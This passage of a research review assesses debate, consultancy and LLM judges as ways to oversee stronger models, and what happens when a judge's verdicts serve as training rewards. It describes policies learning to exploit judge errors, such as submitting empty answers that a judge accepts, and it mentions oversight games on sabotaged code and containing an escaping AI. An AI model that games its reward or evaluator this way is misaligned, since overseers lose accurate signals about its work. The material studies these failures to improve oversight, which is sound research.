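| Open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Open debate | 80% | 50% | 75% |

The consultancy judge has the higher accuracy only because it agrees with a model that is usually right. Its verdicts contain no information about which choices are wrong, and it would score even higher (84%) if it accepted all of them. The verdicts would be useless as a training reward because wrong answers would receive as much reward as right ones. The debate judge's verdicts would at least favour right answers. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that open debate is less likely to reinforce a model's mistakes.

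However, no model in this experiment chose a side. The researchers reused the assigned conversations, keeping the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini gave when asked directly. In the debates, they treated the debater with the matching answer as the one that chose. This method leaves out the main risk of open consultancy, which is that a model trained to persuade might choose whichever answer is easiest to defend. Roger told Kenton and colleagues in an online discussion that testing for this was the experiment he most wanted to see. He also sees open consultancy as a way to learn what a model believes, so he was not surprised that it failed to catch the model's honest mistakes.

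### How much came from the evidence

Khan and colleagues ran both protocols with only quotations or only arguments. The judge did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. It did worse with both than with quotations alone because free argument helped the dishonest side. Similarly, in the first of the Parrish experiments, excerpts helped and arguments added nothing. In Khan's study, 81% of the human judges surveyed said they relied mostly on quotations.

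In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges did better after debates than after consultancies, even though human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and human consultants revealed 5.8%. The amount of evidence therefore can't be the whole explanation. An opponent changes which evidence the judge sees. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get a key passage out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the other side has a strong incentive to quote that passage.

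An opponent could supply the missing passage without rebutting anything the first debater wrote. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested how much rebuttal adds, using debaters trained to win. It compared debate with a setup in which two consultants defended opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge either assessed the consultants separately, and the researchers combined its verdicts, or read both consultants' arguments together. The table shows the judge's accuracy on QuALITY questions.

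| Questions | One consultant | Two, judged separately | Two, judged together | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. Hearing two independent sides together accounted for 8.7 of those points on easy questions and 5.3 on hard ones. The debaters' replies to each other accounted for at most 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones.

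The experiments on the number of rounds also suggest that rebuttal added little. In all three studies that used language models as judges, debates worked about as well as longer ones when both debaters wrote a single argument at the same time and so could not reply to each other. Rebuttal may matter more to people. Of the debates between people that judges got wrong, 25% had ended after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other.

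Most of debate's early success therefore came from showing both sides' evidence to a judge that had none. Better checking contributed much less, perhaps a few points on hard questions. Debate produced little or no gain on the closed tasks, where better checking was the only help it could give.

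## Debate when the judge has the same information

A judge that already has all the facts can gain from debate only if the arguments help it check the answer. DeepMind researchers found little sign of this in a 2024 comparison, but in their main tests they told each debater which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues used a critic that was free to agree, and found large gains for some pairs of models and none for others.

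### A critic that may agree

The programming tasks were 976 competition problems from CodeContests+, which runs each program on hidden test cases. The logic tasks were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

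The procedure has four steps:

1. The stronger model, called the proposer, writes a solution.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it.
3. The proposer and the critic argue for their positions in two rounds, writing at the same time.
4. The weaker judge reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct.

The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how many more points of macro-F1 the judge scored with debate than with consultancy, with 95% confidence intervals.

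| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

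The gap in solving ability between the judge and the model it judged does not explain these results. Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-20B each solved about nine percentage points fewer problems than the model they judged, but of the two, only Qwen3.5-35B gained from debate. Gemini 3 Flash was 50 points behind the model it judged and gained as much as Qwen3.5-35B.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges accept fewer wrong answers. By the paper's counts, Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate, while it rejected correct programs about as often. This improvement is more valuable for a training reward than rejecting fewer correct programs would be.

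On the puzzles, a one-sided defence was risky because it made wrong answers easier to believe as well as right ones. When Opus 4.5, the judge, saw only the solution, it rejected about a third of the correct grids and accepted about 40% of the wrong ones. After reading the proposer's defence, it rejected only 4% of the correct grids but accepted 70% of the wrong ones. With a critic as well, it rejected about 1% of the correct grids and accepted 47% of the wrong ones.

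### What the critic has to add

All the stronger models were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. The two pairings that gained nothing from debate also had this generation-verification gap, so the gap alone is not enough to make debate work.

Elasky and colleagues propose a two-part condition. The critic must classify solutions more accurately than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The table compares the pairings on both parts. The macro-F1 figures are approximate, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

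| Stronger model and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Lone judge's macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.74 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 53% |

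The critic did much better than the lone judge in the three pairings that gained from debate, and the same or worse in the other two. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring this gap before running debates, which a developer can easily do with a small set of problems with known answers.

On the successful pairings, however, the judge's macro-F1 after seeing the critic was within about three points of the critic's own, so the gap between the critic and the unaided judge had to be about as large as the judge's improvement. A developer could have skipped the judge and used the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as the verdict. The reason to keep a separate judge is that a critic may have an incentive to mislead. Nobody had trained these critics to win, so the experiment does not show whether a critic trained to win could mislead the judges.

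The evidence for the second part of the condition is weaker. The checking rates come from Claude Opus, which read samples of transcripts and recorded whether the judge had, for example, traced the program on an input of its own. No person has verified these labels. Both parts of the condition also failed together in the five pairings, so we cannot tell from them that checking matters separately. The gpt-oss judge checked far less once a critic was present, and its macro-F1 barely changed.

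### One objection checked and one ignored

Individual transcripts are better evidence that checking matters. One programming problem gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, reached by attaching all the other nodes directly to the root. The proposer's program wrongly treated any s of at least n as possible. When Qwen3.5-35B judged without a debate, it retraced the examples in the problem statement, added one trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the 2n − 1 minimum. The judge rederived it, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the smallest possible sum was 5, and rejected the program.

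The gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity. A program was correct for every n from 1 upwards but printed 4 instead of 1 for n = 0. The critic pointed to n = 0. The judge then produced a table of test cases that wrongly showed the program using a special rule for n = 0 and printing 1. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Critics also invented errors. On code, they wrongly attacked 4% to 16% of correct solutions, usually after tracing the program incorrectly. One critic left out a line that reduced a counter, concluded that the program would output −1 instead of 3, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. On the puzzles, critics attacked only 1% to 3% of correct grids. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false rule is hard to defend against several worked examples, whereas a false trace looks plausible to a judge that cannot run the program.

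### Rebuttals, prompts and better judges

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that message agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the whole debate. The models were fixed, so this doesn't show whether rebuttals are useful in training. For a single verdict, one critique is also much cheaper than a full debate. With the larger Qwen pairing, it cost about 2.1 cents per problem, compared with 5.9 cents for a full debate and 1.6 cents for the judge alone, not counting the cost of writing the solution.

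Extra text alone did not produce the gain. On the two Qwen code pairings, the researchers had two consultants each defend its own solution without seeing the other's. The larger judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance, and the smaller judge's fell from 0.694 to 0.638. The researchers have not run this comparison on the puzzles.

How much debate helps depends a good deal on the judge's instructions. The original instructions were for the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. Qwen3.5-35B sometimes responded by inventing bugs. In one correct program, it described an error that would occur when a variable equalled −1, although the line just above prevented that. A simpler prompt without these warnings halved debate's advantage, to 7.3 points. The table shows macro-F1 for solutions by Qwen3.5-122B under both prompts, with the usual judge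 and with Qwen3.5-122B as its own judge.

| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

The two right-hand columns hardly change. A better judge or a better prompt improves the verdicts made without a critic, so the advantage of debate shrinks from 14.0 points to 3.3 with the larger judge, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 when that judge also gets the simpler prompt. The 7.3-point figure is therefore the fairer estimate for the smaller judge. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all four arrangements, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format, and debate still gave it no advantage.

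The table's best argument for critics is that the 35-billion-parameter judge with one critique did better than the 122-billion-parameter judge without one (0.846 against 0.801). A developer who trusts the smaller model more can therefore use it as the judge, with a critique, without losing accuracy.

### How far five pairings can go

Elasky and colleagues call the critic-judge gap a well-supported hypothesis within their experiments, not an established law. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable ones, and the researchers tried only the Gemini and Claude models on the puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the online summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, puts more weight on general capability and describes a threshold that the judge must exceed. The data fit both accounts. The tests could also have missed small gains in the pairings where debate appeared to fail,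 up to about three points with gpt-oss and five with the smaller Qwen pairing.

The researchers chose tasks with unusually reliable answer keys. Debate had looked worse in their earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks with a less reliable key. After a debate, judges accepted 90% of the answers that failed the benchmark's tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers attributed this to the benchmark, and later found problems in 57% of its tasks, such as a test that required three files to have the same name. Some of the "wrong" answers that judges accepted after a debate were therefore reasonable.

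They also stopped using maths problems graded by the final answer, because in trial debates the models often reached the right number through faulty reasoning. A critic that correctly points out the faulty reasoning then leads the judge to reject a correct answer.

### Can a debate change a judge's mind?

Carro and colleagues again assigned debaters their sides, and tested whether debate corrects judges who start out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement was that it funded exploratory research into such flights and gave up because they were not viable.

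Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, writing up to 100 words per turn. Neither the debaters nor the judges had a source text. The judges chose a statement and gave their confidence before the debate and again afterwards. The researchers also asked them about the broader topic, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and kept the numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs about it roughly equal.

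The five experiments had 507 participants. Among the 92 who judged an ordinary debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), with 19 switching from the wrong statement to the right one and four switching the other way. Among the 80 in the consultancy experiment, which used a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

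The improvement is real, but the final accuracy is low. With 92 judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and its lead over consultancy's 48.8% could also be due to chance. People who began with a wrong general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement. Confidence gave some indication of whether a judgement was correct. In the debate experiment and another where people also discussed the debate in groups, 75% of post-debate judgements with confidence of at least 85 were correct, though only 28% of judgements were that confident.

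### Are people better judges than models?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares humans and models that started with very different levels of accuracy. GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 84.8% of the time before any debate, so it had far more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct.

The result depends on the judge's starting accuracy, the share of wrong judgements that debate corrects, and the share of right judgements that it changes to wrong ones. The same is true when a model revises its own answers. The table gives both shares, calculated from the paper's figures.

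| Judge | Before | After | Wrong judgements corrected | Right judgements spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 11% |

Three of the five models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and four changed a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones. If a judge made both kinds of change at the same rates as people, debate would improve its accuracy only if it started below about 77%. A judge that started at 85% would lose nearly four points. Much of the contrast in the title therefore comes from differences in starting accuracy, at least for these models.

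The comparison is rough, because the mistakes that remain for a strong model are probably harder to correct, and some of the percentages are based on few cases (Gemini 3 Flash made only 14 mistakes). The changes in overall accuracy are also uncertain. GPT-5.2's gain was barely significant (p = .044), and Claude Sonnet 4's slightly larger loss was not quite significant (p = .068). Claude's accuracy fell about as much after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

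Small open models are a fairer test because they started lower and were much weaker than the debaters. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's loss was statistically significant. At the rates seen in people, a judge starting at these levels would have gained a few points.

Much of the trouble was that the judges favored whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side went first and 42.4% when the false side did. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Averaging over both orders gives a fair measure of the judge but doesn't correct individual verdicts. These judges seem to have failed at weighing two arguments against each other, which they don't have to do when they answer a question directly.

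The researchers also tried to give models the same starting point as people by instructing them to hold a right or wrong general belief. This lowered the initial accuracy of the five larger models to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant gains. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

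Models with a false belief were harder to correct than people with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. But a belief assigned in a prompt is closer to a role than a conviction. The prompt instructed the judge to answer from the assigned point of view and also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that gave more weight to the first instruction would stay wrong even if it knew the answer, and GPT-5.2 usually did know. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these results may partly reflect how models balance conflicting instructions.

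Debate may have turned more correct judgements into wrong ones here than in the experiments on code and puzzles because the debaters were assigned sides. Every judge who initially chose the true statement then faced a capable model arguing that it was false. Elasky's critics were free to agree with a solution, and they left at least 84% of correct solutions unchallenged.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote of their answers. The vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 45.8% and 65.3% when weighted by confidence. These are the highest final scores for people in the study, but voting itself added little, since between 54% and 63% of individuals were right after the debate in the experiments that supplied the groups.

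Discussing the debate with other people did not improve judges' accuracy. In groups of two to four, accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who deliberated with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

All the model panels used the induced beliefs. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. When the copies had to agree on an answer, the discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In these panels, judges in the minority gave up their answer 54% of the time, and judges in the majority 5% of the time. Even without the requirement to agree, the minority switched three times as often as the majority.

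Discussion worked better in panels that mixed different models and personas. In these panels, with seven judges, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 58.3% after the debate and then rose to 64.3% after discussion, a net gain of only three points. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change any method's final accuracy, as one would expect if the judges share the same errors.

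### Measuring the capability gap

These experiments compare a handful of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success changes as the gap between judge and debaters grows. They ran debates with 13 models and gave each two Elo ratings, one for judging and one for debating. The judge wins if it picks the correct answer. They calculated its chance of winning from its judging rating and the debaters' debating rating, using the same formula as Khan and colleagues in their tournament.

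The researchers had every model judge debates by every other model, then chose the ratings that best fitted the results. They plotted these against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The curve they fitted is flat for models too weak to take part, rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. Where the data did not show the flat parts, they used a simpler line.

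The debates ran for three rounds, on 20 questions from each of four datasets. The judge had the same information as the debaters on two of the datasets, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and PrOntoQA (formal logic). On the other two, QuALITY and BoolQ, it could not see the text the questions were about.

On three of the datasets, including both where the judge had the same information as the debaters, a model's judging rating rose with its general ability while its debating rating stayed flat. On BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat. The flat debating rating makes sense because one debater always defends the truth, and a more capable model strengthens both sides. It implies that the judge's ability matters more than the gap in ability between judge and debaters. Widening that gap lowers accuracy if the judge is made weaker, but not if the debaters are made stronger.

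These results may be weaker evidence about debate than they appear, because Engels and colleagues did not compare them with the same judges answering alone. More capable models can answer more of the questions correctly on their own, so their judging ratings might have risen even if the debates had been useless.

In a chain of judges, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted judge of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps that each succeed 72% of the time give a chain that succeeds 52% of the time. With a gap of 400 points on Chatbot Arena, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, the best chain for debate had a calculated success rate of 51.7%. The calculated rates were between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games, which involved finding a hidden traitor, detecting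 sabotaged code and containing an AI that tries to escape.

Debate has a higher success rate than the other games mostly because of how the games are scored. A judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, as Engels and colleagues point out, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. A success rate of 51.7% is barely better than no oversight. The figure is also an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models in the debates were only 274 points apart.

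### Where the three studies agree

All three studies suggest that the judge's ability limits what debate can do, because a stronger debater cannot make up for a judge that invents a line of code or sides with whichever debater speaks first. Engels and colleagues found that judging improved with general ability, but debating did not. In the Elasky experiments, the two judges that gained nothing were the weakest on the programming problems. In the Carro experiments without induced beliefs, the small open models lost more accuracy than any of the larger ones.

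Judges nearly as good as the debaters also have little to gain. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion one removed most of the benefit of debate. In the Carro experiments, the larger models' scores changed by at most about six points in either direction when they had no induced belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained more, but only after false beliefs had given them more mistakes to correct. DeepMind's 2024 comparison had found no benefit when the judge was as strong as the debaters and had the same information. Debate is therefore useful when the judge often gets the answer wrong alone but can reliably test a specific objection. This was true of Qwen3.5-35B on code and Gemini 3 Flash on puzzles. Solving ability alone would not have identified them, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight.

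## Using a lone judge's verdicts as a training reward

The judges in the earlier sections mostly read answers from models that had not been trained against them. When a judge's verdicts are used as rewards, training makes the answers it accepts more common, including wrong answers it accepts by mistake. Over thousands of answers, training is in effect a search for the judge's errors, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the trained model's answers.

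Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a small model to judge maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On ordinary answers, training raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. But when its verdicts were used as rewards, the policy's reward rose sharply after about 450 training steps and its accuracy collapsed, because the policy had begun to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the judge accepted. The original model, though a less accurate judge, caused no such collapse in the same experiment. Both judges could see the correct answer, so a judge without it is probably no safer.

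### Which errors a policy finds

A policy can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes writes an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two rates:

exposure = p × FPR,

where p is the share of the policy's answers that fit some faulty pattern and FPR is the share of those that the judge accepts. Suppose each training step has 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time earns 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, although the judge is more easily fooled by the second.

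The researchers tested this in 36 training runs, using seven judges and 14 known patterns of empty or manipulative answers. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern the judge was most likely to accept came first in only six. Exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97% of the time in the main comparison. The judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers did so 38% of the time, which is worse than chance.

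The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never produced these patterns by itself, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of them. The experiment shows which of several available errors a policy exploits first, but not how often a policy would find one without that fine-tuning.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method compared eight answers to the same problem and gave each accepted answer a weight of

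√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q)),

where q is the share of the eight that the judge accepted. The weight is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, which are roughly the rates on the hard and easy problems. On a hard problem, an empty answer that gets past the judge may be the only one to earn anything.

A judge's errors do much less harm if the policy can't learn to trigger them. If the errors are random, correct answers earn an average reward equal to the judge's true positive rate, and wrong answers earn its false positive rate. Training still favours correct answers as long as the first rate is higher, though more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a model that reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another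 model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The survey contrasts the first result with an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer containing one particular word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time.

### A model rewarded by its own verdicts

In the main experiment by Zhou, the self-judging model was Qwen3-4B and the problems came from the grade-school maths set GSM8K:

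1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model reads each answer, without a key, and accepts or rejects it.
3. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
4. The model goes through these steps once more, and then an answer key shows how it does on 1,319 other problems.

The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The wrong answers became slightly shorter and stayed tidy, so the model did not raise its pass rate by padding them. They contained ordinary arithmetic mistakes that the judge was now more likely to miss.

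Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the policy reply with only a brief trace and a final answer, without the long reasoning it would normally do first. With that reasoning, it got 93% of the problems right. Few developers would train a model this way, but the restriction gave Zhou many wrong answers on which to test the judge.

To check that the judge was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with an answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The result was less consistent when another model, Gemma-3-12B, was both policy and judge. Its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two, while accuracy stayed flat in all five.

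DeepMind's 2026 experiment shows a similar failure, although reasoning was not suppressed and the judge was a separate, weaker model. When Kenton and colleagues trained their policy on Flash Lite's verdicts alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's Matthews coefficient fell. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, compared with 77.3% for training with an answer key. A developer without a key would see only the rising reward and could not tell when to stop training. Training through debate reduced the decline.

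### How large the gap can get

The gap between what the judge reports and the truth follows from its error rates. Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false positive rate, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

pass rate = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR.

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR.

FPR can't be above 1 and FNR can't be below 0, so the gap is at most 1 − a.

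Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones. The model's accuracy was 20.9%, so the share of answers the judge accepted exceeded the share that were correct by about 51 percentage points (0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036). Training widened this gap to 73.5 points. More than two thirds of the final gap therefore existed before training, and a developer could have found that part by checking the judge's verdicts on a few hundred answers already known to be right or wrong.

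The limit of 1 − a only restates the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. It is still useful for seeing where training could do the most harm. The table uses each model's accuracy before training, which sets the right limit only if training leaves accuracy unchanged. If accuracy falls, as it did in DeepMind's run, the limit rises.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
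|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

A small gap does not mean the judge is reliable. In the third row, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because the policy gave few wrong answers. The same judge would leave a much larger gap on problems the policy usually gets wrong, which are the ones a developer most wants the policy to learn from.

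### Why three judges did little better than one

One defence is to add judges from other model families and accept an answer only if every judge accepts it. Zhou tried this on answers from the trained Qwen3-4B policy, with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B as the other two judges. The table shows the share of wrong answers accepted in one of the three runs. The fourth row is the product of the three judges' rates, the share the panel would accept if the judges' errors were independent.

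| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three, if independent | 24% | 47% |
| All three, measured | 44% | 55% |

In its most favourable run, the panel accepted 55%, barely below the 57% that Llama accepted alone. The panel's average over three runs was 65%.

Shared errors explain part of this. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible and half look odd. Each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the odd ones, so each accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But they tend to accept wrong answers from the same half, so the figure is (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2, or 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, it rises to 0.9³, or 73%.

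In Zhou's figures, the second effect matters more by the end of training. All three judges had become more lenient, although only Qwen's verdicts had served as the reward, and three independent judges with those rates would still have let through 47%. Zhou proves that changing the voting rule can't fix this. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is any panel in which an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility. It doesn't cover a judge that runs a program or looks up a source, which could reject answers that the others all accept.

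Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, a larger judge that had no part in the training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that judges' errors also overlap on answers that no policy had optimised. Its panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

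### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found one change that worked, which was to make the judge solve the problem and write down its own answer before using the candidate answer, then accept the candidate only if the two match. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The candidate was in the prompt both times. These rates come from a set of 128 problems and correspond to roughly 64 accepted wrong answers and one.

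This is probably because a judge that has read a solution tends to reproduce it when it "recomputes". Hiding the candidate solution entirely worked just as well. On the full set of 1,319 problems, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate solution accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

A limit on the false positive rate follows from how the method works. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer without being influenced by the candidate. It accepts a wrong candidate only if its own answer is the same wrong answer, and for that it must have failed to solve the problem. So

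FPR ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the share of problems that the judge solves, counting only those on which the candidate is wrong. With s at 93%, the limit is 7%. The recomputing judge's 71.9% was ten times that, which suggests that its "own" answers were not independent of the candidate. The actual rate is usually well below the limit because two wrong answers often differ.

Zhou also used the blind judge's verdicts as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, so the policy had no errors to exploit. But accuracy stayed flat, and the method only stopped the score from inflating. In the Gemma runs, the usual judge could write only 256 tokens, while the blind judge could reason and write 2,048, so some of the improvement there may come from the extra reasoning.

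### When the judge cannot solve the problem

In these experiments, the judge was much better at math than the policy once it was allowed to reason, so it was not the weaker model. The method looks much less promising when the judge really is weak. In the puzzle experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the model it judged solved 62.5%.

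If s is 12.5%, the limit on false positives is 87.5%, which is almost no protection. In practice, though, the judge would seldom accept a wrong grid, because two wrong grids rarely match in every cell. The greater problem is that the judge would reject most correct answers, because it can accept one only if it has solved the puzzle itself. Even if the stronger model had also solved every puzzle the judge solved, the judge would accept just 12.5 of every 62.5 correct answers, or 20%.

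Even with no false positives, these verdicts would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.47, compared with about 0.74 when the same judge just read the solution. A weak judge depends on checking being easier than solving, and it loses any such advantage when it has to commit to an answer first. The reward would also be zero on nearly every puzzle beyond the judge's ability, so the policy could learn little from those puzzles.

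The method is also vulnerable to optimisation when the judge makes consistent mistakes. A policy earns the most reward by always giving the judge's own answer, right or wrong. If a policy starts out better than its judge, training on this reward could make it worse.

Programming experiments show the same dependence on ability. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked its favourite. No model was trained, but picking the judge's favourite from many attempts, like training on its verdicts, favours programs that fool the judge. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the pass rate on hidden tests was 58.8 points. Making the judge commit to its own solution first raised the gap to 63.7. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same change reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7. Correct programs can look quite different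 from each other, so the judge can't require a candidate to match its own solution exactly. A judge that has written a bad solution may then accept a candidate because it has the same flaws.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tried the method with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python functions in 12 batches of eight, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. The two functions that scored best on the judge's verdict and some visible tests served as the starting point for the next batch. The table shows how many of the 96 functions in each of two runs scored well but failed hidden tests.

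| Task | Judge reads the function | Judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

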